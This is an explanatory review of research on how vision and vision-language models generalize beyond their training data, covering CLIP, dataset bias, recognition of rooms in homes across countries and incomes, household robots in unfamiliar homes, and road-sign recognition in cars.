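Language therefore helped indirectly, by letting researchers use more varied pictures that nobody had sorted into categories. YFCC comes from the same website as much of ImageNet, so new sources can't explain its advantage. The two collections differ in how their pictures were selected, since YFCC took people's uploads with little filtering. This fits the earlier finding that each round of searching and checking makes a collection tidier, though Fang and colleagues did not test which property of the pictures mattered.

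### Recognizing something new, or having seen it before

A network can score well on sketches of dogs because it has learned what dogs look like in general, or because its training data contained many sketches of dogs. CLIP was trained on 400 million pictures from the web, so the second explanation is quite possible, and if it is right, the sketches would not be out-of-distribution for CLIP.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested whether CLIP does well mainly because its training set contains close look-alikes of the test pictures. For each test picture, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set. They then deleted every picture that resembled the test picture more closely than that one from LAION, a huge public collection of captioned images, and trained CLIP again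 on the rest. This left CLIP with no closer matches to the test pictures than a network trained on ImageNet would have. Accuracy fell on some tests but stayed high overall, so close look-alikes can't be the main reason for CLIP's success.

The deletion still left many other sketches and paintings in the training data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, a 2024 paper from the same group, removed whole styles. When a network trained only on natural photographs had to recognize drawings, much of the performance disappeared. CLIP does generalize from the sketches it has seen to quite different ones, but it depends heavily on having seen sketches.

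Radford and colleagues had found a case of this themselves. CLIP correctly read only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard test from the 1990s, while a very simple classifier using the raw pixels did better. They looked for similar pictures in CLIP's training data and found almost none. In their view, CLIP does little to solve the underlying problem and instead depends on the training collection being large enough to leave nothing out, which they call a "naive assumption".

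Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured how much exposure a network needs, in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. They counted how often thousands of concepts appeared in five web collections and compared the counts with the zero-shot accuracy of 34 models on the same concepts. Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

accuracy ≈ a + b · log10(number of training images with the concept)

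As an invented example, if a is 20% and b is 10 points, a concept with 100 training images gets 40%, one with 10,000 gets 60%, and one with a million gets 80%. Raising the rarest concept to 60% would take a hundred times as many pictures of it. If its share of the web stays the same, the whole collection has to grow a hundredfold.

This is a correlation, and common objects might be easier for other reasons, such as clearer photographs. But the trend held when Udandarao and colleagues controlled for the similarity between training and test pictures, and models of all kinds did poorly on a new test of rare concepts. The result is also compatible with the look-alike experiment, which deleted some pictures but left many others of the same objects. Together, these findings suggest that a web-trained network recognizes common objects in unusual positions well, as in ObjectNet, but is much worse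 at recognizing objects that rarely appear online. Recognition of these rare objects improves slowly as the training data grows.

### The naming game with much larger collections

Web collections varied enough to represent the visual world should be hard to tell apart. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) returned to the task of identifying which collection a picture comes from, on which a classifier had some success in 2011. They used three collections: YFCC, with 100 million Flickr pictures; CC, with 12 million captioned pictures from across the web; and DataComp, with a billion pictures from a general crawl of web pages. After training on a million pictures from each, a network identified the right collection for 84.7% of new pictures, compared with 33.3% for random guessing.

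Twenty volunteers, all with a background in machine learning, got only 45.4% right in the game, even though they could browse the training pictures for as long as they liked. The network did well on every set of three collections chosen from a group of six, scoring over 80% on 16 of the 20 possible sets. When it had to tell all six apart, it scored 69.2%, against about 17% for guessing.

To test whether the network was only recognizing a technical trace, such as the way each collection compresses its files, Liu and He blurred the pictures, added noise, changed the colours and shrank them. Accuracy fell, but it was still 68.4% at 32 by 32 pixels, a size at which compression traces are mostly gone. They also checked for memorizing by drawing three sets at random from YFCC alone and training a network to tell them apart. It could memorize small training sets, but on new pictures it did no better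 than chance. The differences between the real collections are therefore patterns that recur from picture to picture.

Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, investigated what those patterns are. They stripped most of the information from each picture, trained a new network on what was left and measured how accurately it could still identify the dataset each picture came from. With the original pictures and a shorter training run, accuracy was 82.0%.

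| What remains of each picture | Collections named correctly |
|---|---|
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Estimated distance of each point | 73.1% |
| A map of which kind of thing is where | 69.8% |
| A one-sentence description written by a model | 63.8% |
| Labelled boxes around objects | 61.9% |
| All the pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| One average colour | 48.5% |

Subject matter, shape and layout each help identify which collection a picture came from. Texture does too, since cutting the pictures into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and shuffling them hardly lowered the score on this task. Even a picture's average colour helped somewhat, because YFCC's pictures are darker than those in the other collections.

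YFCC, which comes from a site where people share personal photographs, has many outdoor scenes and groups of people. DataComp leans towards digital graphics and single products on plain backgrounds, and has the fewest kinds of object per picture. CC falls between the two. When Zeng and colleagues had a language model summarise descriptions of CC's pictures, the summary mentioned well-ordered interiors, including cosy bedrooms. This evidence is indirect, because the descriptions also came from a model, but it suggests that the larger collections still include staged bedrooms.

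Filtering probably explains some of DataComp's characteristics. It kept pictures that resembled ImageNet's and pictures that CLIP scored as matching their captions, which favours centred objects and images containing text. Biases in the older pictures carry over into the new collection, as they did with the last filter for Places.

### Why a recognizable collection need not be a harmful one

A high score in the naming game proves that the collections are not random samples of the same set of pictures, but not that a network trained on them will make mistakes. If every picture in one collection had a small watermark in the corner, a classifier could identify that collection every time, yet a network trained on it might recognize cars just as well. Two collections may also differ because each covers something the other lacks, in which case combining them is better than making them alike.

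A low score wouldn't prove that the collections are sound, either. The three random samples of YFCC were impossible to tell apart, yet each had the same excess of outdoor scenes as the full collection.

Measuring the harm from differences between collections requires testing networks on pictures from elsewhere. Liu and He did a version of this with a training task that needs no labels, in which a network learns to recognize altered copies of the same picture. On YFCC's pictures, a network trained on YFCC had a loss of 1.76, while networks trained on the other five collections had losses between 1.94 and 2.33. Each of the other collections also gave the lowest loss on its own pictures. With the total number of images held constant, training on an equal mixture of all six gave the lowest average loss, 1.87, compared with 1.91 to 2.25 for single collections. The differences therefore do some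 harm, and mixing sources reduces it. But these losses come from a substitute task, so they don't show how many bedrooms or road signs a network would misread.

### What newer models still get wrong

The best networks no longer trail people on ObjectNet as they did in 2019. Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025), at Meta, report in *Perception Encoder* that their largest network, which also learned from captioned web images, scores about 88% on ObjectNet zero-shot and about 85% on ImageNet. Choosing among the 113 categories ObjectNet shares with ImageNet is easier than choosing among ImageNet's 1,000, so the odd angles and rooms may still lower accuracy somewhat, but most of the original drop has gone.

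Many current vision-language models join an image network of this kind to a language model to answer questions about pictures. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested eleven fairly small models with freely available weights on pictures altered in 133 ways. On MMBench, a broad set of multiple-choice questions about images, nine models answering directly got about 88% right with the original pictures.

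The size of the loss had little to do with how bad a picture looked to a person. Severe darkening lowered scores by only 1.6 points on average, while a mild version of "glass blur", which makes a picture look as if it were behind frosted glass, lowered them by 8.1. Turning pictures upside down led to a loss of 10.3 points, more than all but three of the 42 other kinds of change at full strength. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from changes that disturb fine spatial detail, such as resizing and warping. Saxena and colleagues call the models "semantically strong but spatially fragile" and suggest, without having tested it, that the cause is the way their image networks divide a picture into small patches.

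The 10-point loss on upside-down pictures is far smaller than the original drop on ObjectNet, and some of it may come from the test's design. The benchmark uses the same correct answers for the flipped pictures, even though a flip can change what is on the left or make writing unreadable. Most of its other changes to the pictures are artificial, and Taori and colleagues found that artificial distortions are a poor guide to how networks handle new photographs. The benchmark is better evidence about damaged or badly processed images than about unusual scenes.

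Larger models have not removed all such weaknesses. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) fitted curves to the errors of five series of vision-language models and extended them to unlimited model size and image detail. The predicted error fell to 1% or less in 72% of the fits for perception questions, but levelled off at 20% or more in another 20%. These are extrapolations, and each covers a whole group of questions, but they suggest that scale will solve most perception tasks and not all. Counting may be one of the exceptions. On *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of basic visual abilities, the models tested, including GPT-6-Astra, had counting accuracies from 4.6% to 27.5%.

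*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 544 questions that most people find easy. Some have pictures and some are only text, and they are arranged in groups of four close variants. In one question, the model is shown several coffee mugs and has to count those in the foreground with no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and across the variants.

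Much of that fall is a matter of arithmetic. A system that is right 97% of the time, with errors at random, will get four answers in a row right in

0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 = 89%

of cases. The lower figure therefore doesn't point to an extra fault in the models, but it is closer to what matters to somebody who relies on a system all day. Weaker models lost far more, and one that could solve practically every group at least once was consistent on only 19% of them.

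Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with these errors than with text, presumably because reasoning can't recover a detail the model misread in the picture. The percentages don't estimate how often models fail on easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues started only from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries in May or June 2026, and they chose those whose failures would look most absurd. They also wrote the questions to test single skills such as counting, so a mistake doesn't show that the scene was unlike the training data. According to Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, models made significant progress on the test in the six months before its release.

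## 2023 to 2026: Recognition in ordinary homes

Web-trained networks score highly on ObjectNet, but its labels cover objects, not rooms. These scores don't show whether the networks would also recognize the lived-in bedrooms and kitchens that Fouhey and colleagues' scene classifier got wrong in 2017.

### A million photographs of homes

Greene, Josyula and colleagues (2024), in *Digital divides in scene recognition*, tested older scene networks on nearly one million photographs of homes, none of which showed people. They also tested GPT-4V, an OpenAI vision-language model that is now several generations old, on parts of the set. The smallest of their three collections had 1,193 photographs of bathrooms, bedrooms, kitchens and living rooms from Dollar Street, the set of household photographs from 54 countries. The other two came from the rental site Airbnb. One had 118,690 photographs from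 219 countries and territories, and the other had 795,856 from counties across the United States. The researchers left out hotels and the more expensive half of the homes in each region.

The six scene networks had learned their labels from Places365, as had the network that mislabeled the kitchens. All six did much worse on Dollar Street than on Places365's own test images. ResNet-50's top-1 accuracy, for example, fell from 55% to 33%, and its top-5 accuracy fell from 85% to 62%. The networks were more accurate in richer families' homes and in more developed countries.

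To measure confidence, Greene and colleagues calculated the entropy of each network's 365 probabilities:

entropy = −(p_1 · log2 p_1 + … + p_365 · log2 p_365)

Entropy is zero if the network puts all the probability on one label, and about 8.5 bits if it spreads the probability evenly over all 365. On the international Airbnb pictures, the average was 3.09 bits in the most developed countries and 3.23 bits in the least developed. These averages are equivalent to choosing among 8.5 and 9.4 equally likely labels, so the networks were only slightly less confident in the least developed countries. Within the United States, income was also linked to confidence, but the census figures together explained less than 1% of the variation, and with 800,000 pictures even a tiny effect is statistically significant.

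On Dollar Street, the networks' wrong answers tended to have high entropy, so their outputs did show some uncertainty about unfamiliar rooms. Greene and colleagues suggest using entropy as a proxy for accuracy on unlabelled pictures. Averaged by continent, entropy and accuracy were almost perfectly correlated, though there were only four continents to compare.

The researchers picked out nine Places365 labels that would be insulting for a home, including "slum", "jail cell", "landfill" and "burial chamber". At least one of these was among a network's first five guesses for 27% of the Dollar Street pictures, compared with 1.4% of the US Airbnb pictures. On Dollar Street, poorer homes got these labels more often. A dim room with bare walls may look more like the jail cells in web photographs than like the bedrooms. Counting five guesses makes the 27% figure look worse, because a network has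 to give five labels even if it is fairly sure of its first.

Greene and colleagues also compared CLIP's embeddings of the pictures with those of 20 pleasant and 20 unpleasant words. Pictures of richer homes were closer to the pleasant words. The researchers treat this as a sign of hidden bias, but the unpleasant words included "poverty" and "filth", and CLIP may have matched some of them to what the pictures showed.

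### What GPT-4V called the rooms

Greene and colleagues asked GPT-4V to name each place in a single word or phrase. They grouped countries by the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines income, education and life expectancy.

| Country's level of development | Dollar Street, correct | Dollar Street, vague answer | Airbnb, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43% | 37% | 79% |
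| Medium | 56% | 34% | 80% |
| High | 79% | 15% | 81% |
| Very high | 91% | 5% | 82% |

GPT-4V recognized 91% of the Dollar Street rooms from the most developed countries, but less than half that share from the least developed. Families live in these rooms, so the higher figure is good evidence that a web-trained model can recognize a room that doesn't look like an advertisement. The remaining errors seem to depend more on whose home it is than on how tidy it is, but Greene and colleagues did not sort the rooms by tidiness, so they could not separate the two effects.

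Many of GPT-4V's failures were answers such as "room" or "dwelling". If the researchers marked these as wrong, which is consistent with the figures, vague answers account for 37 of the 57 points of error in the least developed countries, and definite mistakes for only about 20. GPT-4V may have used a general word when its confidence was low. Greene and colleagues also suggest that OpenAI may have trained it to avoid words that could offend. The model gave an insulting label to at most 3% of the Dollar Street pictures in any group, and to none of the labelled Airbnb pictures.

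GPT-4V's accuracy on the Airbnb pictures differed by only three percentage points between the poorest and richest groups, which could be chance. The older networks had a much larger gap on the same 887 pictures. Their odds of a correct first guess in the least developed countries were about 27% of those in the most developed, which would reduce an accuracy of 50% to 21%. GPT-4V's advantage comes partly from the scoring, because it could answer in its own words while the networks had to choose the right one of 365 labels.

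GPT-4V was less accurate on Airbnb than on Dollar Street in the richest countries, although listing photographs might be expected to be easier. The Dollar Street set had only four kinds of room, while the Airbnb pictures could show any part of a home, so only the accuracy gaps between rich and poor within each collection can be compared.

### What a listing photograph leaves out

Airbnb hosts post photographs to attract paying guests, so they have a reason to tidy up first. They also choose which rooms to show, and many of the poorest homes are not for rent. After the researchers' checks, one Airbnb picture remained from Yemen and 1,334 from Montenegro.

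This selection can hide most of a real gap. As an invented example, suppose that a model is right on 90% of rooms that look like listing photographs and on 50% of all others. If 80% of rooms in rich countries look like that and 40% of rooms in poor ones, its accuracy is

0.80 × 90% + 0.20 × 50% = 82%

in rich countries and

0.40 × 90% + 0.60 × 50% = 66%

in poor ones, a gap of 16 points. Now suppose that such rooms are ten times as likely as others to appear in a listing. By the formula for tidy bedrooms, they then make up 98% of the listings in rich countries and 87% in poor ones. Accuracy rises to 89% and 85%, and only 4 of the 16 points are left. Greene and colleagues' three-point gap on Airbnb is therefore probably too low as an estimate for ordinary homes, and the 48-point gap on Dollar Street is closer to what a poor family would experience.

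In the United States, GPT-4V's accuracy ranged from 80% in lower-income counties to 91% in higher-income ones, on 570 pictures from seven counties. Some of that 11-point gap could reflect staging rather than the homes themselves, if hosts in higher-income counties take better photographs.

Software can now furnish an empty room in a listing photograph, and image generators can produce an interior that never existed. Either kind of image could end up in a web-scraped dataset. Greene and colleagues' study can't show the effect of these images, because the researchers did not separate digitally furnished rooms from real ones, and they collected their international listings in spring 2021, before AI image generators were in wide use.

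### Photographs made to order

Instead of scraping pictures from the web, Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) built *GeoDE* by paying more than 4,500 people in Africa, Latin America, Europe and three parts of Asia to photograph 40 kinds of object, such as stoves, toothbrushes, houses and road signs. The 61,940 pictures are spread roughly evenly across the objects and the six regions. Nobody had to find an object interesting enough to post, so mundane and worn things were more likely to be included. The stoves look more used than ImageNet's, and more of them have only one or two burners.

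Ramaswamy and colleagues compared GeoDE with GeoYFCC, a set of Flickr pictures that other researchers had chosen to cover more countries. A simple classifier correctly identified which of the two sets a picture came from 96.3% of the time. That result alone is weak evidence about the effect of scraping, because the two sets cover different objects and regions, and the classifier distinguished GeoDE from Dollar Street almost as well. The researchers therefore plotted pictures of one object in one region at a time, placing similar pictures close together. GeoDE and GeoYFCC pictures still fell largely into separate clusters, while GeoDE and Dollar Street overlapped much more. This supports the idea that scraping itself changes what an object looks like in a dataset, but the researchers judged the overlap by eye, and plots of this type can exaggerate the distance between groups.

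GeoDE's pictures are not candid either. The instructions were to photograph a single, well-lit object, with nothing in front of it, so that it filled at least a quarter of the picture. The average object in SUN's photographs of whole scenes fills far less.

CLIP recognized 85.8% of the European pictures and 78.7% of the African ones. Regional differences were much larger for some objects. It recognized 95% of stoves in the Americas but 67% in East Asia, and 88% of fences in Europe but about 60% in Africa and South-East Asia. It did worst on "dustbin", at 37.3%, probably in part because the list of categories also includes "waste container".

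To test GeoDE as training data, the researchers kept the number of images at 38,353 and replaced about three quarters of the ImageNet pictures with GeoDE pictures. They retrained only the last layer of a network. Accuracy on GeoDE's test images rose from 66.9% to 87.8%, but much of this gain could come from learning the style of the collection. Dollar Street is a fairer test because neither version had trained on it. Average accuracy on 13 shared objects there rose from 60% to 69%. Accuracy rose most for light fixtures, from 36% to 63%, and fell slightly for stoves, medicine and dustbins.

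Ramaswamy and colleagues also repeated Torralba and Efros's exchange-rate calculation. On the Dollar Street test, it took 3,000 GeoDE images to match a classifier trained on 250 Dollar Street images, so a GeoDE image was worth 250/3,000, or about 0.08, of a Dollar Street image. On the GeoDE test, all 4,788 available Dollar Street images together could not match 250 from GeoDE, which puts the value of a Dollar Street image below about 0.05. GeoDE's images are worth more, as the researchers conclude, but both values are very low even though both collections set out to show ordinary objects around the world.

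The GeoDE pictures cost $1.08 each, or about $67,000 in total, not counting the researchers' time. At that price, a collection the size of CLIP's training set would cost $432 million. Commissioned pictures are therefore more practical as a test or a supplement than as a replacement for web pictures.

### Robots in unfamiliar kitchens

A robot that tidies a bedroom has to find the pillow, wherever it is, so the general label "room" isn't enough. It often has to do this from close range, where the Places365 network did worst in 2017. Web photographs also don't record how to move an arm, so robot developers have to collect much of their data in real rooms. They can therefore measure how many homes the training data must include before a robot can work in a new one.

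The robotics company Physical Intelligence did this with π0.5, a model that takes camera images and an instruction such as "clean the bedroom", writes the next step, such as "pick up the pillow", and then moves the robot. According to the paper *π0.5* (2025), the training data included about 400 hours of recordings of two-armed, wheeled robots doing chores in about 100 homes. It also included recordings from other robots and, from the web, captioned images and questions about images.

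The researchers trained versions of the model on wheeled-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Every version saw the same number of different samples, so any improvement had to come from the variety of homes, not the amount of data. They tested each version in mock kitchens and bedrooms that were not in the training data. The tasks were putting dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and laundry in a basket, and making a bed. Performance generally rose with the number of locations. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as a comparison model trained on data from the test rooms.

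This differs from almost every earlier experiment, which found a clear advantage for training data from the place of the test. But the result depended on the rest of the training mixture. A model trained only on data from the test rooms, without data from the other robots or the web, did significantly worse.

Results in three real homes were similar to those in the mock rooms. The scores give partial credit, so a robot that puts half the dishes in the sink gets about 50%. They also depend on both recognition and physical skill. *π0.5* lists physical failures, such as cabinets that are hard to open, and visual ones, such as the robot's arm hiding the spill it should wipe.

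Web pictures taught the robot to recognize more things, but it learned to work in ordinary rooms mainly from data recorded by robots. In one experiment, Physical Intelligence asked the robot to move named objects into a drawer. *π0.5* (2025), the company's summary of the work, reports that removing the web data cut success from 94% to 74% for kinds of object that the robot data did not include, but only from 83% to 82% for familiar kinds. Removing the recordings of fixed robot arms in other homes cut success with unfamiliar objects to 31%. On the full household chores, removing the web data made no significant difference.

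Variety in training may help less as it grows. *RoboCasa365* (2026), which presents a set of simulated kitchens for training robots, reports the robots' success in ten new kitchens after training on different numbers of others.

| Training kitchens | Layouts × visual styles | Success in new kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 × 1 | 29.6% |
| 25 | 5 × 5 | 39.6% |
| 2,500 | 50 × 50 | 44.7% |

Using five visual styles instead of one, with the same layouts, added 10 points. Then increasing the number of kitchens a hundredfold added only 5 more. At least in this simulation, much of the benefit came from the first few changes in how a kitchen looks.

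### Thirty rented homes

In July 2026, the start-up Sunday Robotics reported that its robot Memo folded laundry with a 99.1% success rate in homes it had never entered before, handling clothes from baby sizes to 8XL. The company tested Memo in employees' homes and Airbnbs, according to News Anyway's *Sunday Robotics Home Robot Folds Clothes in Unfamiliar Houses with 99.1% Success* (2026). The 99.1% rate is the highest for any household task in new homes, but the company does not yet consider Memo reliable at other tasks, such as vacuuming or organizing toys.

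The broadest test came in September, when the company Figure sent humanoid robots into 30 unfamiliar homes near San Francisco to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026), the robots had practised the tasks elsewhere, with other toys, towels and bedding, and Figure did not adjust the model, Helix 2.5, between homes. A trial counted as a success only if the robot completed the whole task without anybody stepping in for safety. Helix 2.5 succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%), while an otherwise identical model without its general training succeeded in 9%.

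A rule against partial credit makes small differences look large. If a robot puts away each toy correctly 96% of the time, with errors at random, it clears a room of 14 toys in

0.96^14 = 56%

of attempts. If it handles each toy correctly 84% of the time, it clears the room in only 9%. Figure's rates are averages over three tasks, so this is an illustration, but it shows why Helix 2.5's score is not comparable with π0.5's.

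Figure did the general training of Helix 2.5 from scratch on Index, its own collection of everyday human activity, and used no web photographs. People record the activity with a phone app and wearable cameras. Леви reports in the Russian newspaper Kommersant (*Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*) that more than 86,000 people contribute each week, adding about 35 minutes of video every second. These recordings can include dull moments, such as opening a microwave, that Fouhey and colleagues could hardly find online.

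The weaker model had no general training, so the jump from 9% to 56% does not prove that everyday video is better than web pictures. Figure's previous model, Helix 02, started from a vision-language model and so offers a rougher comparison. It needed data from the site where it would work. Helix 2.5 matched Helix 02's single-site success rate in the 30 new homes with half as much task data, according to 凤凰网's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), but the two models also differ in other ways.

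The homes may also have been easier than most. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock (2026), wrote that the company had rented them, and a rental may hold less clutter than a home where a family has lived for years. Figure's staff brought the toys, towels and bedding, so the mess was partly staged, but the furniture was already there.

The research group Epoch AI warns that most robot demonstrations still show systems tuned to one task in one setting, and that nobody should assume a skill will transfer unless a test has shown it. The robot maker 1X lets buyers of its home robot NEO book a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar or complicated tasks, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

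## 2024 to 2026: Reading unusual and unfamiliar road signs

A car has only a few seconds to read a road sign that may determine its speed for several kilometres, whereas a home robot that can't identify an object can stop and wait for help.

Software has to find a sign in the camera image, name it, and apply it by working out what it requires of this car at this moment. If the sign is a small red ring with a 30 inside, a detector may miss the ring against a busy shopfront, or a classifier may take the 30 for an 80. Software that reads the number correctly can still apply it wrongly, because the limit may cover only an exit lane or only school hours. The Tesla that kept stopping for the stop sign on a billboard had found and named the sign correctly but applied it wrongly.

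Errors in these tasks accumulate. As an invented example, suppose a system finds 95% of signs, names 95% of those correctly, and applies 90% of the correctly named ones as it should. It then handles

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 81%

of signs correctly, but a test of naming alone would give it 95%.

### How a sign becomes unusual

Each country sets its own standard for road signs, so designs, colours and languages vary between countries. Standardization should still make signs easier for software to recognize than bedrooms, but within one country a few signs are very common and many are rare. An American driver may go for months without seeing a sign for golf carts or a trauma centre.

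LED signs can also cause trouble because their lights may flash on and off too fast for people to notice. A camera with a short exposure can catch some of the lights while they are off, which leaves gaps in the sign's number in the image.

Many other signs are easy to recognise but hard to apply. A plate under a speed limit may restrict it to certain hours or vehicles. Researchers who used Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system, for 100 days found that it had trouble with time-restricted limits, such as those in school zones (University of Queensland, 2026). A panel over a motorway can give a different rule for each lane. Temporary signs conflict with the car's map, and robotaxis have missed signs announcing that a ramp was closed. Some signs apply to other traffic, such as a speed limit for a parallel road. Some European lorries and coaches show their own maximum speed on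 a round rear sticker that looks much like a speed-limit sign.

### A million cropped signs

In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested how well networks name signs from many countries. They merged existing collections from Germany, China, Iran, Russia, the United States and elsewhere, added pictures from the web, and sorted everything into 454 classes. The resulting dataset, TS-1M, has 1.27 million images. Altered copies, such as rotated or blurred versions, enlarged the collection by about 30%, so roughly 975,000 of the images are originals.

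The researchers trained 19 networks on these images. ResNet50, an ordinary image classifier, and CLIP, which had already learned to match web pictures to captions, show the main pattern.

| Test images | ResNet50 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 92.6% | 95.3% |
| Region or dataset left out of the sign training | 89.0% | 93.5% |
| Rare classes | 83.8% | 92.9% |
| Crops smaller than 30 × 30 pixels | 87.7% | 93.1% |

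To test the networks on unfamiliar regions, Zhao and colleagues chose ten existing collections and trained each network ten times, once for each collection. Before testing on Polish signs, for example, they removed the Polish collection and every other Polish image from the training set. One collection covers the whole world, so they removed only that collection when testing on it. CLIP did better than ResNet50 on nine of the ten collections. Its largest lead was on the Polish signs, where it scored 97.2% and ResNet50 scored 84.6%.

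The two tests use different pictures, so the drop from 92.6% to 89.0% doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost on signs from a country left out of training. CLIP scored higher on Turkish signs (97.7%) than on the ordinary test, without any Turkish training images. Measuring the loss would require testing a network on the same Turkish pictures with and without Turkish signs in its training. Leaving out one European country also keeps many similar designs from its neighbours in the training set. Most of the test signs must have belonged to classes that other countries' images still covered, because the networks could not otherwise have named around nine in ten of them.

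On rare classes, those with fewer than 40 test images, ResNet50 falls nearly 9 points below its ordinary score, while CLIP falls only about 2. The training set is about 4.4 times as large as the test set and has the same mix of classes, so a rare class has fewer than about 180 training images, counting the altered copies, whereas a newly designed sign has none.

CLIP's advantage on rare and foreign signs fits the earlier finding that varied web pictures make a network more robust. But Zhao and colleagues point out that the networks also differ in design and in how they were adapted, so the test can't identify one cause. CLIP may also have seen web pictures of similar signs from the missing region. Web training wasn't enough by itself, however. Before training on TS-1M, CLIP named only 7% of the signs from the list of class names, and 10% when the researchers added descriptions of each sign's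 use and rules.

Small crops represent distant signs. In a picture 1,920 pixels wide that covers a 60-degree view, a sign 0.6 metres wide fills 30 pixels at a distance of about 33 metres. A car travelling at 50 km/h reaches the sign 2.4 seconds later, and one at 120 km/h reaches it in one second. A car that has to slow down before the sign must therefore recognise it from farther away, when it fills fewer than 30 pixels, or use a camera that captures more detail.

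All these tests used pictures already cropped around the sign. Cropping removes most of the clues about which road or lane the sign governs, and whether it stands on a post or is printed on a billboard. The networks also had to choose from a fixed list, so the accuracy figures don't show whether a system would recognize that a sign's design is new to it. Zhao and colleagues list detection and whole-system tests as future work.

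### Signs made of several parts

A list of classes works for a stop sign but not for a panel over six lanes. If each lane can have one of five arrows, there are

5^6 = 15,625

possible panels, before anyone adds a bus lane or a time restriction. Most of these combinations will never appear in a training set, although each arrow appears often.

*SignReasoner* (Wang, Lin and Zhao, 2026) tested vision-language models on 195 complex Chinese road signs. One sign bans all trucks from a road between 6:00 and 22:00, and trucks of 1.5 tonnes or more at all other times. Each model had to describe the sign, and a person marked the description correct only if it covered every element accurately and explained the sign's purpose. The best open model tested zero-shot, InternVL3-78B, got 68.0% right. In the paper's examples, the models miscounted arrows or linked a U-turn ban to the wrong lane.

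The researchers, who work at Huawei, then trained two much smaller models to break each sign into parts by function. There are four kinds of part: directions to a destination, lane rules, general notices and construction warnings. The models fill in a form for each part. The form for a lane, for instance, has one field for its arrow and another for any vehicles it is reserved for. The models can then read a new sign as a new combination of familiar parts.

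The researchers trained the model in two stages. In the first, the model learned to describe the sign in words and then fill in the form. Human annotators supplied the forms, and the model wrote the descriptions. After each round of training, it wrote better descriptions, which the researchers used for the next round. Two rounds worked best. In the second stage, the model practised on its own and received a higher reward the closer its form was to the correct one.

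The first model's accuracy at describing signs rose from 48% to 73%, and the second's from 54% to 80%. Both filled in 84.1% of the forms correctly, up from 38% and 43% before training. The training used only 726 signs. Training the same models on 5,000 ordinary descriptions brought them to just 58% and 71%, so breaking signs into parts evidently helped. The second stage contributed little, raising the score on the forms by 0.5 to 1 point, which is one or two signs out of 195.

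Wang and colleagues don't report separate scores for signs with combinations of parts that weren't in the training set, so the gain could partly come from practice with Chinese signs and with the form. All the signs were Chinese and cropped. A car using this method would still have to determine which lane it was in to know which arrow to follow.

### Driving-test questions

Human drivers learn many signs from a handbook before they see them on the road. In *Passing the Driving Knowledge Test*, Wei, Liu and Ohn-Bar (2025) tested whether general vision-language models had learned the same knowledge from the web. They placed 220 American signs in a driving simulator, varied the weather, light and distance, and asked the models multiple-choice questions about the pictures.

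OpenAI's GPT-4o got about 94% right. Its accuracy fell to 79.4% when the wrong answers came from the same category of sign, such as other speed limits. This version is closer to what a car must do, because a car is more likely to mistake one speed limit for another than for a playground sign. On 1,303 real photographs, some with partly hidden or badly lit signs, GPT-4o scored 84.7%. On the simulated signs, LLaVA-1.5, a small open model, scored about 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing. Training on the simulated questions raised its accuracy on the real photographs from 41% to 52%.

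GPT-4o did much worse when it had to decide who should go first at a junction, scoring between 51% and 60% depending on the layout and the camera's position. These questions involve the positions of several cars as well as traffic rules, so they don't test only how well the model applies signs. But the results show that a model can read nearly all the signs correctly and still misjudge what a driver should do.

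GPT-4o is now several generations old, and the best current models probably do better on both kinds of question, but a car's computer may not have enough memory to run them. Theodoridis, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception*, calculate that InternVL3-78B, the best of the untrained models on the Chinese signs, needs about 156 gigabytes of memory just to load, compared with the 64 gigabytes in a computer commonly used in self-driving cars.

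They therefore tested models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, about a twentieth of InternVL3-78B's size, on simple questions about traffic scenes. The questions covered objects up to 50 metres away and included 250 simulated pictures of signs. The best model averaged about 60% overall, and a small group of people averaged about 85%. Telling left from right was especially hard for the models, and a system that confuses the two can't reliably follow a lane panel.

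### Speed limits in cars on sale

Millions of drivers already have cars that read road signs. Since July 2024, the European Union has required Intelligent Speed Assistance in every new car. The system uses a camera, map data or both to determine the speed limit, displays it, and warns the driver or slows the car if it is going too fast. The driver can override it by pressing the accelerator. The rule doesn't apply in Great Britain, but manufacturers usually sell the same equipment there, according to Fleet World's *New government under pressure to adopt vehicle safety regulations*.

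To approve a speed limit warning system, testers drive about 250 miles on a variety of roads. According to Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*, the system must show the correct limit for at least 90% of that distance, so it can be wrong for about 25 miles and still pass. It must also be able to display a new limit within two seconds of passing the sign.

Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety centre that rates cars for insurers, tested in 2026 how well this rule predicts a driver's experience. Its testers drove three cars a total of about 4,500 miles. They measured accuracy by distance, as in the rule, and also recorded whether each car showed the correct speed limit whenever the limit changed.

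| Car | Correct by distance | Correct at changes of limit |
|---|---|---|
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |

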